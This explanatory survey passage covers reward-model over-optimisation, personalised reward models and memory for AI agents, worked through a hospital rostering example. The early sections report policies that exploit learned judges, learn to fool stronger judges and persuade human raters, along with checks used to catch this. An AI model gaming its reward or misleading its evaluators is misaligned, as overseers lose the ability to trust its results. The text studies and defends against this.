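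Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had less success with a KL penalty in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained policies for up to 1,200 steps against language-model judges that scored without reasoning first. The penalty didn't prevent over-optimisation at any strength they tested, and larger judges only delayed it. A penalty can therefore delay over-optimisation, but the results still need checking.

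A KL penalty discourages useful changes as well as harmful ones. Ackermann and colleagues instead penalise the size of the gradient, which steers training away from places where a tiny change in the policy would sharply change the learned score. They argue that these places often reflect errors in the reward model. Their penalty raised the results above to 59.2% on everyday requests and 67.8% in mathematics. Without any penalty, the gradient grew as the policy began to exploit the judge, so a team can monitor it for early warning without collecting human judgements. The warning could fail if the reward model is wrong over a broad region where its score changes little.

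Ensembles look less promising than they did in 2023. An ensemble can cautiously use the lowest of several reward models' scores, so that a solution has to score well on all of them. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* reports that this can substantially reduce over-optimisation, especially when labels are noisy, but that even reward models with different pretraining share some errors. When Wang and colleagues rewarded policies with the lower of two scores from different model families, the trained policy beat the original in 61.4% of comparisons, compared with 66.6% for ordinary training and 60.4% for a length penalty.

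Random checks worked better in the same experiments. The researchers replaced the learned score with the true one on a random share of the training answers, and deducted a penalty if the learned score had been far too high. Checking 20% of answers with a small penalty raised the win rate to 71.4%. Checking 2% with a penalty ten times as large raised it only to 67.2%, although the expected penalty was the same. Training used about 307,000 answers, so even the 2% version needed over 6,000 checks, which is feasible for a stronger model but not for a ward manager.

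### Setting up the checks

For the ward, a small *n* and regular checks by the manager are the most practical protection. Some of the feedback budget needs to be set aside for these checks. In their prompting experiments, Ye and Benton used most expert judgements to detect over-optimisation and choose between proxies, rather than to teach the proxy. They collected about 100 judgements after every 50 training steps. If the manager can make 200 judgements in a quarter, the ward might reserve 80 of them for four checks of 20.

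At each check, the manager could compare 20 new drafts with the previous version's drafts for the same months, without knowing which is which. The team should set the stopping rule in advance, such as stopping if the new version wins six or fewer comparisons. If the two versions are equally good, this rule stops training by mistake about 6% of the time. A check this small can also miss a gradual decline. The rule stops training 61% of the time if the new version's true win rate is 30%, but only 25% of the time if it is 40%.

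The ward also needs a rule for plateaus. If the learned score keeps rising but the new drafts win only about half the comparisons in two consecutive checks, more training is probably adding nothing the manager values.

The checks can also track how well the proxy agrees with the expert. Ye and Benton calculate the correlation between the proxy's and the expert's scores for different solutions to the same problem, then average it over the problems. Pooling the scores from all the problems can mislead, because both might score every roster higher in a month with few leave requests. Measuring this correlation accurately took about 1,000 judgements, so the ward would get only a rough figure. A falling correlation suggests that the policy is starting to produce solutions that the proxy scores unreliably. But a positive correlation doesn't guarantee progress, since the expert's scores sometimes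 fell while it was above zero.

When a check fails, the manager should judge the system's latest drafts, and the team should refit the reward model on the old and new judgements together. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) compared ways of doing this over four rounds, using small language models, with a larger reward model replacing the human judges. Pooling all the comparisons worked better than using only the newest or taking a sample from each round. Most methods improved little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

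Restarting the policy from its original version in each round was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from an over-optimised version often failed to recover, even with a newer reward model. Ye and Benton also found over-optimisation hard to reverse, which is why they checked so often in the prompting experiments. Best-of-*n* doesn't change the policy itself, so the ward can easily recover by going back to a smaller *n*.

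The judgements from a failed check can help train the next reward model, but they can't then serve as an independent test of it. The checks are also only as reliable as the judge. Liu and colleagues found that a policy can learn to fool even the stronger model that stands in for the expert. Policies can also learn to persuade human raters, which a later section covers.

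## Adapting to a new person or problem from few examples

When a new manager takes over the ward, the old manager's penalties may no longer apply, and the new manager may give only five judgements in the first week, too few to fit a reward model from scratch. *Meta-learning* trains a system on many people or tasks so that it can learn a new one from a few examples. Here, the system learns from earlier managers' judgements what to assume about a new manager and how much to change those assumptions after each new judgement.

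### A shared average with individual departures

The simplest version needs no neural network. Suppose managers on other wards have used the system, and their penalties for a refused leave request average 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The system asks the new manager four times, about different rosters, how many hours of overtime they would accept to avoid one refusal. The answers are 3, 7, 13 and 17 hours, which at 1 point per ten hours give penalties of 0.3, 0.7, 1.3 and 1.7. These average 1.0, and the noise in a single answer has a standard deviation of about 0.6.

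If the managers' penalties and the noise both follow normal distributions, the best estimate lies between 0.4 and 1.0:

estimate = 0.4 + *k* × (1.0 − 0.4), where *k* = *S*² / (*S*² + *N*²/*n*)

*S* is the spread among managers (0.2), *N* is the noise in one answer (0.6), and *n* is the number of answers.

- With 4 answers, *k* = 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.09) = 0.31, and the estimate is 0.58.
- With 40 answers that also average 1.0, *k* = 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.009) = 0.82, and the estimate is 0.89.

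Statisticians call this *shrinkage* because it pulls a person's estimate towards the group average. Roster B beats roster A once the penalty passes 0.5. Before the first answer, the system would give a 31% chance that this manager's penalty is above 0.5. After four answers the chance is 69%, which is enough to show B first instead of A, but not enough to stop asking questions.

The result depends heavily on *S*, which the system also has to estimate. If 0.2 comes from only five earlier managers, the true spread could plausibly be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.57. A spread of 0.12 gives an estimate of 0.48, at which the system would still recommend A, while a spread of 0.57 gives 0.87. A hospital with only a handful of past managers therefore has little basis for deciding how fast to adapt to the next one.

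### Four ways to learn from earlier operators

For an essay or a computer program, nobody can list in advance the few numbers on which people differ, so the system must also learn them from earlier operators. All the methods below need several judgements from each of many people. In a typical arrangement, *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) divides each person's comparisons into a reference set, for inferring what the person wants, and a target set, to which the inferred reward model must apply.

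One approach learns a starting point from which a few gradient steps are enough. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, use a technique called model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which repeats four steps:

1. Pick an earlier user and set aside a small share of that person's comparisons (10% in their experiments).
2. Start from the shared weights *w*₀ and take a gradient step on the small share, which gives personal weights *w*.
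3. Measure the loss of *w* on the person's other comparisons.
4. Change *w*₀ in the direction that would have lowered this loss.

Training therefore optimizes the starting point for how well it works after adaptation. In the earlier roster update, one choice of B moved the penalties from 1 and 0.4 to 0.88 and 0.64. MAML would measure how well 0.88 and 0.64 predict that manager's remaining choices, and adjust the original 1 and 0.4 to improve those predictions. Cai and colleagues also give more weight to people whose loss stays high after adaptation, so that the starting point doesn't suit only the majority.

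*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) infers a hidden variable for each person. An encoder network turns the person's comparisons into a probability distribution over a short list of numbers, and a second network uses those numbers to score solutions. The two networks train together on earlier users. After that, a newcomer's comparisons only have to pass through the encoder. A version in *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) converts 8 comparisons into 16 numbers.

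Comparisons reveal only differences between scores, so such a model may spread one person's scores over 10 points and another's over 1, which makes it harder to train a policy for both. Poddar and colleagues keep the scores within a common range. A more basic failure is that the model can learn to ignore the hidden variable, which leaves one reward model for everyone. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that this happens when data is sparse and the scoring network is too powerful. To prevent it, they create fictitious annotators with opposite preferences and use the contrast to guide the encoder.

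A third approach scores every solution on a few shared components and learns only how much weight each person gives them:

*r*(*x*) = *w*₁*φ*₁(*x*) + … + *w*_K*φ*_K(*x*)

With two components, the system needs to learn only two numbers about a new person. Cai and colleagues also used this form and found that using more than two components barely helped. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) split each person's weights into a population average and an individual deviation from it, and penalise large deviations. This extends the shrinkage calculation to text.

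Limits on the weights can prevent a model from capturing differences in taste. LoRe, an earlier method, requires the weights to be positive and add up to 1, so with a single component it treats everyone as having the same taste. On synthetic users with opposing tastes, LoRe with one component predicted 51% of choices, while the version by Eldagla and colleagues, which allows negative weights, predicted 89%.

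A language model can adapt to a new user by reading their labelled examples in its prompt, without changing its weights. *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to do this. Each training step puts some of one user's labelled comparisons in the prompt and applies a preference loss, such as DPO's, to another comparison from the same user. Optionally, the model first writes a description of the user and then uses it to answer. Five two-way choices can distinguish at most 2⁵ = 32 kinds of person, so the model must rely on what it learned about earlier users for the rest. Singh and colleagues generated over a million synthetic preferences for training because real ones are hard to collect at that scale.

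### Results on people left out of training

Cai and colleagues compared versions of all four approaches on newcomers in two datasets. In PRISM, a dataset of feedback on conversations with AI, each newcomer supplied about three conversations. In the other, people compared summaries of Reddit posts, and each newcomer supplied 50 comparisons. The table shows how often each method, built on the same pretrained reward model, predicted the newcomers' other choices.

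| Method | Conversations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 64.2% | 67.8% |
| Hidden variable (Poddar and colleagues) | 64.0% | 67.7% |
| Shared components (LoRe) | 63.1% | 68.6% |
| Small network that reads the newcomer's examples | 64.2% | 68.0% |
| Learned starting point (Cai and colleagues) | 64.9% | 69.0% |

Only the learned starting point beat the single model on both datasets, by about one percentage point. The paper's best figures for newcomers, 65.2% and 69.6%, come from using a newer underlying reward model than the rival methods used. For the worst-served tenth of newcomers on PRISM, accuracy was 38%, which is worse than guessing. Part of that is chance, since each person had few test choices and accuracy would be low for some people under any model, but accuracy clearly varies widely around the 65% average.

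Eldagla and colleagues found no gain from adapting to individuals. They tested 60 newcomers from Community Alignment, a dataset of preferences collected in five countries. The population average predicted 66.6% of their choices. Fitting each person's departure from that average lowered accuracy to 65.4% with 5 comparisons and 66.1% with 50. Individual departures didn't help even for people in the training data who had more than 200 comparisons.

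The method finds individual preferences when they are strong. The researchers altered the numerical representations of real PRISM answers so that two groups of users had opposite preferences. With 15 comparisons per person, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The real differences between people in these datasets are therefore probably weaker, or take a form the method can't represent.

They also traced LoRe's much higher published accuracy to a formatting mistake. The released code stored each chosen answer as plain text and each rejected answer as a list, with brackets and quotation marks. A model could identify the chosen answer by its punctuation, and it scored about 98% on held-out data because the test answers had the same flaw. Accuracy fell to about 59% once the formatting was corrected, no better than the reward model it started from.

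In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) report larger gains from a generative reward model. It takes three of a person's past comparisons, generates a description of the person and a weighted list of criteria for the current request, and then scores the answers. The model is first trained to imitate evaluations written by OpenAI's o3. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for correct choices and for evaluations that cover the preferences users had stated, and a last stage focuses on hard cases.

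On Chatbot Arena users, the version with 8 billion parameters correctly predicted 72.7% of choices, compared with 67.2% for an ordinary reward model of the same size. On PRISM the figures were 65.3% and 63.3%. Accuracy depended heavily on the number of examples. On Chatbot Arena, it was 59.8% with one past comparison, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. With one or two, the method did worse than the ordinary model, which is not tailored to the person.

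The test on unseen people is less convincing. Zhang and colleagues used LaMP-QA, a collection of questions from online forums, and gave the reward model three past interactions from each person. It then ranked six language models by how well they answered. Across three topics, the ranking's average correlation with a reference ranking was 0.638, compared with 0.619 for a general model about 30 times as large. With only six items to rank, the smallest possible change in one topic's correlation is 0.057, which would shift the average by 0.019, the entire difference between the two models. The reference ranking also came from language models applying each user's criteria, not from ratings by the users.

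### What the personalisation benchmarks measure

*Personalized RewardBench* (April 2026) contains 2,830 questions from LaMP-QA. Each has two answers of good general quality, one written to meet the asker's criteria and one written to avoid them. The best result in any of the three topic areas was 75.94%, by Gemini 3 Flash on lifestyle questions. Newer models have since replaced those tested, so this isn't the limit for current models.

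The main test also gave the models no information about the asker, so they could succeed only where the asker's criteria matched what most people want. When Gemini 3 Flash received the asker's actual criteria, it scored 98% to 99%. Gemini had also written the answers from those criteria, which may have made the task easier. Even so, the main difficulty seems to be working out what the asker wants.

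Adding the asker's earlier questions to the prompt made general reward models less accurate. Using a separate model to first convert those questions into a list of likely criteria restored the lost accuracy, and often gave better results than using no history. Similarly, in *PersonaFeedback* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which used 8,298 test cases judged by people, retrieving material about a person's interests worked no better than giving the model no information about the person, while an explicit description of the person helped considerably. Even with a description, the best models of the time scored only about 71% on the hardest cases, where the human judges agreed only moderately.

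For the ward, this suggests turning the manager's first answers into a sentence the manager can correct, such as "You would accept about six hours of overtime to avoid one refusal."

*Personalized RewardBench* tested whether its benchmark scores predict better solutions by using six reward models to pick the best of 16 answers and to train policies. The rank correlation between benchmark scores and the quality of the results was 0.26 for picking answers and 0.37 for training. These correlations were higher than those for two older personalisation benchmarks, but six models provide only weak evidence. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score produced the second-best results in both tests.

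### When earlier people are a poor guide

Synthetic users are easy to generate, but they can be more uniform than real ones. To make theirs more varied, Singh and colleagues had a language model list several viewpoints on a question before writing an answer from each. They also rewrote any user description that was too vague to imply a clear preference. This rewriting makes the training examples consistent, but it removes the indecision of real people, such as the painting specialists who sometimes reversed their own choices.

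The trained model's answers beat those of an unpersonalised model 87% of the time with synthetic users and 70% with real people. The first figure is an average over three kinds of task, while the second covers only open-ended questions, so some of the gap may come from the difference in tasks. The 70% result is still good evidence that training on synthetic users can help real people.

A system can also assign a newcomer to an existing group of users. P-GenRM sorts users into 50 groups and can add scores based on the preferences of similar people in the newcomer's group. On PRISM, averaging 16 evaluations based on the person's own history with 8 based on similar people raised accuracy from 65.3% to 68.1%. Most of that gain came from averaging more evaluations, since 32 based on the person's own history reached 67.7%. Using only the 8 similar people gave 57.7%, below the ordinary reward model's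 63.3%. Using 16 similar people instead of 8 alongside the 16 personal evaluations lowered accuracy to 64.6%.

Suppose the ward's earlier managers fall into two types, those who protect leave and those who limit overtime. No mixture of the two can represent a newcomer who cares mainly about fair weekends, however many questions the newcomer answers. A warning sign is that predictions stay poor as answers accumulate. The system then needs a new feature for weekends, because reweighting the old ones won't help. A later section covers the dangers of fitting one person too closely.

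### Moving to a new kind of problem

A new manager gives different weights to overtime and refused leave, but the rosters still have both. If the same manager starts planning operating-theatre lists, the features change, and the penalty for refused leave no longer applies. A method's success with new people is therefore no evidence that it will succeed with new problems, which far fewer experiments address.

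The most encouraging result concerns writing style. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PersRM-R1*, trained a reward model to read one sample of an author's writing and judge which of two texts matches it better. The larger version was right about 94% of the time on authors it hadn't seen, and 92.3% of the time on blogs, interviews and chat logs, which weren't in its training data. But the second test used only three authors, and style probably varies less between subjects than opinions about what makes a good plan. A general language model with 70 billion parameters also scored 93.7% without special training.

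Results on preferences are less promising. Eldagla and colleagues learned a population average from PRISM and applied it to Community Alignment, which has different people and questions. It predicted 59.8% of choices there, fewer than the original reward model (63.6%) or an average learned from Community Alignment itself (70.5%).

One person's preferences can also depend on the topic. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who wants short answers while driving and expressive ones in casual conversation. When they had o3 judge answers for PRISM users, it was right 63.9% of the time with a description inferred for the current request and 58.5% with one fixed description per person. The methods also differed in other ways, but the result fits the idea that examples from one topic can mislead on another.

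The shrinkage calculation shows how much to discount such examples. Suppose the new manager's four answers all concerned ordinary months, and the system now has to draft a Christmas roster. Managers' Christmas penalties have the same average and spread as their ordinary ones, but the correlation between the two is only 0.3. The system should then make only 0.3 of the usual adjustment:

0.4 + 0.3 × 0.31 × (1.0 − 0.4) = 0.46

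This puts roster A ahead again. Even with unlimited answers about ordinary months averaging 1.0, the estimate for Christmas would reach only 0.58, the same as four answers about Christmas itself would give. To estimate the correlation, the system needs judgements from earlier managers who assessed both kinds of roster, so it has to record both the person and the type of problem with each judgement.

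## Carrying lessons from one session to the next

In March, the manager tells the system not to leave new nurses alone at night. If the system drafts April's roster without that information, the manager has to repeat the correction. *Continual learning* means updating a system from a stream of such experience without losing what it learned earlier. The system needs a place to store each lesson and a way to detect when the lesson stops applying.

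### Where a lesson can be kept

| Place | How fast it changes | Inspecting and deleting | What it may overwrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written note | Within a message or two | Anyone can read or delete it | An older note, or a newer instruction if the system applies the note too rigidly |
| Record of past cases, which the system searches for similar ones | As soon as the system saves a case | People can read and delete cases, but can't see what the model infers from them | Nothing, though old cases can crowd out new ones |
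| Reward model | After refitting | A few penalties are readable, but a network isn't. Removing a lesson means refitting without it | The scores of all later solutions |
| Small set of weights for each user | In under a second or overnight, depending on the method | Unreadable. The whole set is easy to discard, but a single lesson is hard to remove | The user's earlier lessons and some general ability |
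| Main model | After a training run | Unreadable. Removing a lesson usually means retraining from an earlier copy | Any of the model's abilities, for every user |

Most of the ward's corrections belong in written notes, where the manager can check them. A trade-off such as the penalty for refused leave fits better in the reward model, as a number. Deleting a note won't remove the lesson if the same comment also went into a reward model or a training run, so the system should record everywhere it used each comment.

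Notes and past cases can be used together. *HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the raw conversations and trains a language model to write new notes from them for each request. On questions about users whose preferences change, a large agent answered 53.7% correctly with these notes, which had a median length of 515 tokens (words or parts of words). It scored at most 48.9% with any of five other compact memory systems. With the full history of about 32,000 tokens it scored 56.9%, so the much shorter notes do lose some evidence.

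### The life of one correction

An AI system can store a correction, retrieve it and still repeat the mistake. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, collected corrections that one person had given to coding agents (AI systems that write and edit software) over about two months. They then gave six models new tasks with 29 checks of whether the work followed this person's preferences:

| What the agent had | Checks passed |
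|---|---|
| No information about the preferences | 31.6% |
| Mem0, a system that stores and retrieves facts from past conversations | 42.5% |
| All the rules as text | 55.0% |
| Only the relevant rules as text | 54.0% |
| Relevant rules with explicit conditions, checked during the work | 70.1% |

With Mem0, the agents still violated 57.5% of the preferences. Some repeated a rule in their plans and then broke it. In response, Zhou and colleagues built TellOnce, which processes each correction in several steps.

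TellOnce first decides whether a correction should last. "Be detailed this time" changes one answer, while "from now on, be more detailed" changes the stored rule. In a test on 192 instructions, TellOnce stored 113 of the 120 lasting ones and none of the 48 temporary ones. It also held back all 24 that didn't make clear when they applied.

The next step is to decide whether a correction applies to this roster, to every roster on this ward, or always. "No split shifts while two senior nurses are away" should expire when they return. The manager has to repeat a correction if its scope is too narrow, but a scope that is too wide can change other wards' rosters without anyone noticing. When the scope is unclear, it is safer to apply the correction only to the current roster and ask before extending it.

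A stored note should keep the manager's own words alongside the system's interpretation. For example:

- Rule: a nurse who qualified less than 12 months ago needs an experienced colleague at night.
- Source: "Don't leave the new nurse alone at night", ward manager, 3 March.
- Scope: this ward, all rosters.
- Exceptions: none.
- Review date: 1 September.

TellOnce then prepares a check for the rule, using a short program for simple requirements, such as a word limit, and a language model for those that need interpretation. Before activating the check, TellOnce tests it on invented cases that follow the rule, break it or fall outside its scope. If no check works reliably, the rule remains written guidance.

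For each new request, TellOnce selects the rules that seem relevant and tells the agent that the user's current instructions take precedence over them. Selection gets worse as the collection grows. TellOnce found 93% of the relevant rules in a collection of 47, but 80% in a collection of 497. This doesn't affect the 11 hours' rest, which is a hard constraint in the solver.

A later correction may revise an existing rule instead of adding one. TellOnce chose the right kind of update for 15 of 16 real corrections, but it got both the kind of update and the rule to update right for only 13. Most of the errors occurred when several rules were similar. Showing the manager the old and new wording together could prevent some of these errors.

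Zhou and colleagues tested the whole process with three simulated users. After a learning period, the agents worked on new tasks without further corrections. The table gives the share of answers that broke at least one preference, with PGMem, the best of the other memory systems, for comparison.

| Agent | ClawArena, PGMem | ClawArena, TellOnce | MemoryArena travel planning, PGMem | MemoryArena travel planning, TellOnce |
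|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 73.6% | 34.7% | 36.5% | 13.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.5% | 39.2% | 15.6% | 12.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.1% | 68.8% | 32.7% | 14.5% |

The agents completed about as many tasks as before. Checking helped most on ClawArena, a set of long tasks in a changing workspace. GPT-5.6 Luna's violations were still at 49.8% when it was given the relevant rules as text. Checking and revising lowered them to 34.7%. In travel planning, the rules alone lowered violations to 14.3%, so checking added little.

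These are large gains, although agents still broke a preference in at least a third of the ClawArena answers. The same language model simulated the users, wrote the rules and judged the violations, so it may have interpreted its own corrections better than it would a person's. When Zhou and colleagues compared their simulated user with five real researchers, it predicted well when a researcher would correct the agent, but it identified the same underlying preference only 67% of the time.

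### Retiring a preference

If a system deletes a preference that the manager withdraws but keeps the old conversations, it may infer the preference from them again. HabitusMem therefore keeps its note of the preference and gives it a status. "Active" means the preference still holds, "superseded" means a newer one has replaced it, and "retracted" means the user asked the system to stop using it.

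Agents don't reliably respect retractions. Lu and colleagues gave two large models notes on ten topics. When a newer preference had replaced an old one, each model answered correctly nine times out of ten. When the user had retracted a preference, one model answered correctly once and the other twice, even though the notes recorded the retraction every time.

It seems safer to withhold retracted notes from the model that drafts rosters. A separate checker can still use them to catch a draft that follows a withdrawn preference. If the manager wants the information erased, the system must also delete the original conversation and anything derived from it.

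### When the manager's preferences change

*Preference drift* is a change over time in what the same operator wants. The manager may not mention the change, or even notice it until a roster looks wrong.

In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) studied an agent called PAHF, which collects feedback before and after it acts. The agent asks a question if a request is ambiguous and its notes don't resolve the ambiguity. If the result is wrong, the user corrects it and the agent updates its notes.

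The experiment had four phases. Agents first learned simulated users' preferences, then handled new requests without feedback. The researchers then changed the users' preferences, let the agents learn again, and tested them on new requests. In one set of tasks, agents fetched and placed objects in a simulated home or office, and in the other they chose products. The table shows success in the two test phases.

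| Feedback the agent could use | Objects, original preferences | Objects, changed preferences | Shopping, original preferences | Shopping, changed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, and no memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions before acting | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections afterwards | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Both | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

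On the object tasks, the agent that only asked questions did worse after the change than an agent with no memory. Its notes were out of date but seemed unambiguous, so it stopped asking. Corrections alone worked nearly as well in the final tests as corrections and questions together. Questions helped mainly by preventing mistakes while the agent was still learning.

Liang and colleagues also prove a bound on the expected number of errors. Suppose there are *T* tasks, a fraction *γ* of them are ambiguous, and preferences change *K* times. The agent can ask *k* questions about each ambiguous task, and each question has *m* possible answers. The expected number of errors is then at most of the order of:

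*K* + *γT*/*m*ᵏ

The first term covers tasks that look clear. After each change in preferences, the agent makes one mistake, then updates its notes when the user corrects it. The second term covers the *γT* ambiguous tasks. Each well-chosen question divides the remaining chance of error by *m*, so *k* questions divide it by *m*ᵏ.

Suppose the manager's preferences change 4 times over 200 tasks, 30% of the tasks are ambiguous, and the system asks three yes-or-no questions about each of those. With the unknown constants set to one, the formula gives:

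4 + (0.3 × 200)/2³ = 4 + 7.5 = 11.5 errors

Without questions, the total would be 64 errors. Asking three questions per ambiguous task lowers it to 11.5, but the manager has to answer 180 questions. A fourth question per task would lower the total to 7.75, so the manager would answer 60 more questions to avoid fewer than four errors. More questions can't reduce the 4 errors caused by changes in preferences.

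The real number of errors could be much higher. The proof assumes that every question splits the possibilities evenly, that the answers are correct, and that one correction fixes the notes after a change. If the manager answers each question correctly 90% of the time, all three answers will be correct only 73% of the time. A change that affects overtime, leave and weekends may also take several corrections.

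The system can look for gradual changes itself. Sun, Zhang and Zeng (2025), in *Preference-Aware Memory Update for Long-Term LLM Agents*, compare an average of the latest observations with an average that changes slowly. After each observation, the slow average becomes:

slow average = *β* × old slow average + (1 − *β*) × latest observation

The change score is:

|recent average − slow average| / (*ε* + √(variance of recent average + variance of slow average))

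Here *ε* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose the manager has long accepted 6 hours of overtime to avoid one refusal, and *β* is 0.9. After three answers of 12 hours, the recent average is 12 and the slow average is 7.6. If the denominator is 1.5, the score is 2.9. After only one answer of 12, with the recent average still taken over three answers, the score would be 0.9. A threshold of 2 would therefore detect the sustained change but not a single unusual answer.

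Sun and colleagues designed the method for features of conversation such as length and formality. They evaluated it by the quality of answers about long conversations, which is weak evidence of how often it detects a real change. A temporary staff shortage could also produce a high score, so the system should ask the manager before revising the stored preference.

### Gains over twenty sessions

In *MULTISESSIONCOLLAB*, Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues (2026) measured how much an agent's memory helps over time. They gave each of 100 simulated users three preferences, such as wanting short answers or several options. Each user completed 20 sessions on each of five problem sets. After every session, the agent wrote down what it had learned about working with that user.

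| Memory used with Llama 3.3 70B | Problems solved | Times the user had to restate a preference, per session | Messages per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8% | 2.98 | 16.0 |
| Mem0 | 43.3% | 2.19 | 15.1 |
| Notes after each session | 46.4% | 1.96 | 14.5 |

The need for corrections fell fastest over the first five sessions and changed little over the last ten. Mem0 tended to save facts about the problem, while the session notes described how the user liked to work.

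The quality of the notes mattered. The smaller Qwen 2.5 7B solved 36.2% of problems without notes and 35.2% with its own notes. After reinforcement learning that rewarded notes for covering everything the user had asked for, it solved 39.6%.

The benchmark probably exaggerates the effect of memory on problem-solving, because its simulated users refused to use correct information if the answer broke one of their preferences, and real people are usually more flexible. Mehri and colleagues also ran a study in which 19 people each had three sessions with an agent that had memory and three with one that didn't. By the third coding session, the median conversation took 6 turns with memory and 10 without. Participants found the memory less helpful when they switched between writing, mathematics and coding.

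### Keeping a person's history in weights

Written notes take up space in the prompt, and the model has to interpret them every time. Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RPMem*, store the history in a small set of weights for each user instead. An encoder turns each session into a block of numbers, *q*ₜ, and a learned gate blends it with the existing memory:

*h*ₜ = *z*ₜ · *h*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − *z*ₜ) · *q*ₜ

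Here *h*ₜ is the memory after session *t*, and *z*ₜ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old memory to keep. The gate sets a separate *z*ₜ for every number in the block. If *z*ₜ stays at 0.9 for one of those numbers, 35% of a session's contribution to it remains after ten more sessions, compared with 0.1% if *z*ₜ stays at 0.5. A decoder then converts the memory into LoRA (low-rank adaptation) weights, a small set of adjustments to a language model whose own weights don't change.

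On PERMA, a test of preferences that develop over many sessions, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 85.5% with RPMem and 72.5% when it read the full history. Replacing the gate with an average of the sessions lowered the score to 45.5%. After 64 sessions, RPMem took 0.04 seconds to add another, compared with 12.6 seconds for Mem0. Its memory stayed the same size as the history grew.

The added weights slightly reduced the model's general ability. Accuracy fell from 72.0% to 70.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 75.2% to 73.8% on school mathematics. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, it fell from 81.7% to 77.9%. The IFEval drop matters most for the ward, because a system that remembers old preferences also has to follow new instructions.

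If developers replace the language model, RPMem lets them keep the stored memories and train only a new decoder. But people can't read the memories, and the gate blends sessions together, so to remove one session an engineer would have to rebuild the memory from the others, which requires keeping the original conversations. Zhao and colleagues say that text remains valuable when a question needs precise evidence and a source.

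Text is the better choice for one ward. With monthly rosters, 64 sessions would take more than five years, so saving a few seconds on each update hardly matters.

### Updating the main model

Developers can also train the main model on what users say, so that a lesson from one person helps everyone. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) do this without ratings or a separate reward model. They take an answer the user has already replied to and compute the probability of each token in it twice, once as before and once with the user's reply added to the prompt. The training signal for a token is:

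log(probability with the reply / probability without it)

Suppose the manager replies, "You left the new nurse alone on Thursday." If the reply lowers the probability of the Thursday assignment from 20% to 5%, the signal is log(0.05/0.20) = −1.39, and training makes that assignment less likely. Parts of the roster that the reply doesn't affect get a signal near zero.

The researchers trained four models on 14,000 real conversations. Qwen3-8B improved on all five tests, rising from 49.3% to 51.9% on the AlpacaEval helpfulness test. Qwen3-4B rose from 37.9% to 46.1% on the same test but fell from 9.0% to 7.8% on difficult mathematics and coding requests. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) describes two other ways to use such conversations. One rewrites a poor answer according to the user's reply and trains on the original and rewritten answers as a pair. The other ranks answers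 with a reward model that takes the user's longer history into account.

Training on new lessons can cause *forgetting*. The same weights support many abilities, so a change that improves rosters can make the model worse at an older task. If the training data no longer includes that task, nothing corrects the damage.

*Replay* mixes examples of earlier tasks into the new training data. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which a tiny model learned addition, reversing digits, sorting digits and a second kind of addition, one after another. Adding examples that the model had generated itself stopped it from forgetting the earlier tasks. On average, training on the old model's outputs has the same effect as penalising the KL divergence from that model. Developers can also use a small learning rate to limit how much each training step changes the model. Unlike the answers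 to arithmetic tasks, a manager's preferences can change, and replaying old choices can preserve a preference that the manager has since dropped. The system should therefore remove retired preferences from the replay data.

Replay also can't make up for bad lessons. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had a very small language model shop in a simulated online store by day. Every night, a set of LoRA weights was trained on attempts that a judge had accepted as successful, along with the 150 most recent training examples. Each morning, the model was tested on the same tasks, which it never trained on.

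When the judge had access to the true outcome, the exam score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week, and in a year-long run it stayed between 55 and 64 after the second week. When the model judged its own attempts using the user's comments, its score peaked at 52 around day 6, returned to its starting level by day 14 and ended the year at 5. Three other ways of setting up the LoRA weights, meant to protect earlier learning, didn't stop the decline.

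Kongsilp then used a separate model to judge success from users' reactions. One version counted polite thanks as approval, as when a user thanked the model for trying and left without buying anything. Three of five runs collapsed after the first night because they had trained on one to three of these failures mislabeled as successes. A stricter version accepted only clear verdicts on the result. Four of its five runs scored 53 to 60 on day 14 but only 9 to 22 by day 60, even though almost all their lessons were correct. Kongsilp links this decline to too few lessons.

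The models in these experiments had only 0.6 billion parameters, and larger ones may be more stable. Even so, a ward that gets a few corrections a month has little reason to retrain a model on them nightly.

### Testing for four common failures

An old rule can override a new instruction. To test for this, the ward can store a 30-hour overtime limit and then write, "You can use up to 45 hours this month to avoid refusing leave." The next draft should use the extra hours if they help. The following month's draft should return to the 30-hour limit. If it doesn't, the system has stored the temporary exception as a lasting rule.

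A system can also apply a local preference outside its intended scope. The ward can test for this with two requests that differ only in whether the preference applies. If the manager bans leave in Christmas week, the ban should affect the December roster but not February's. Lu and colleagues ran a similar test with preferences that applied only when the user was with a partner. When the user was alone, one model answered correctly in all ten cases and the other in only two, although both had the same notes. The ward should therefore repeat the test whenever it changes the underlying model.

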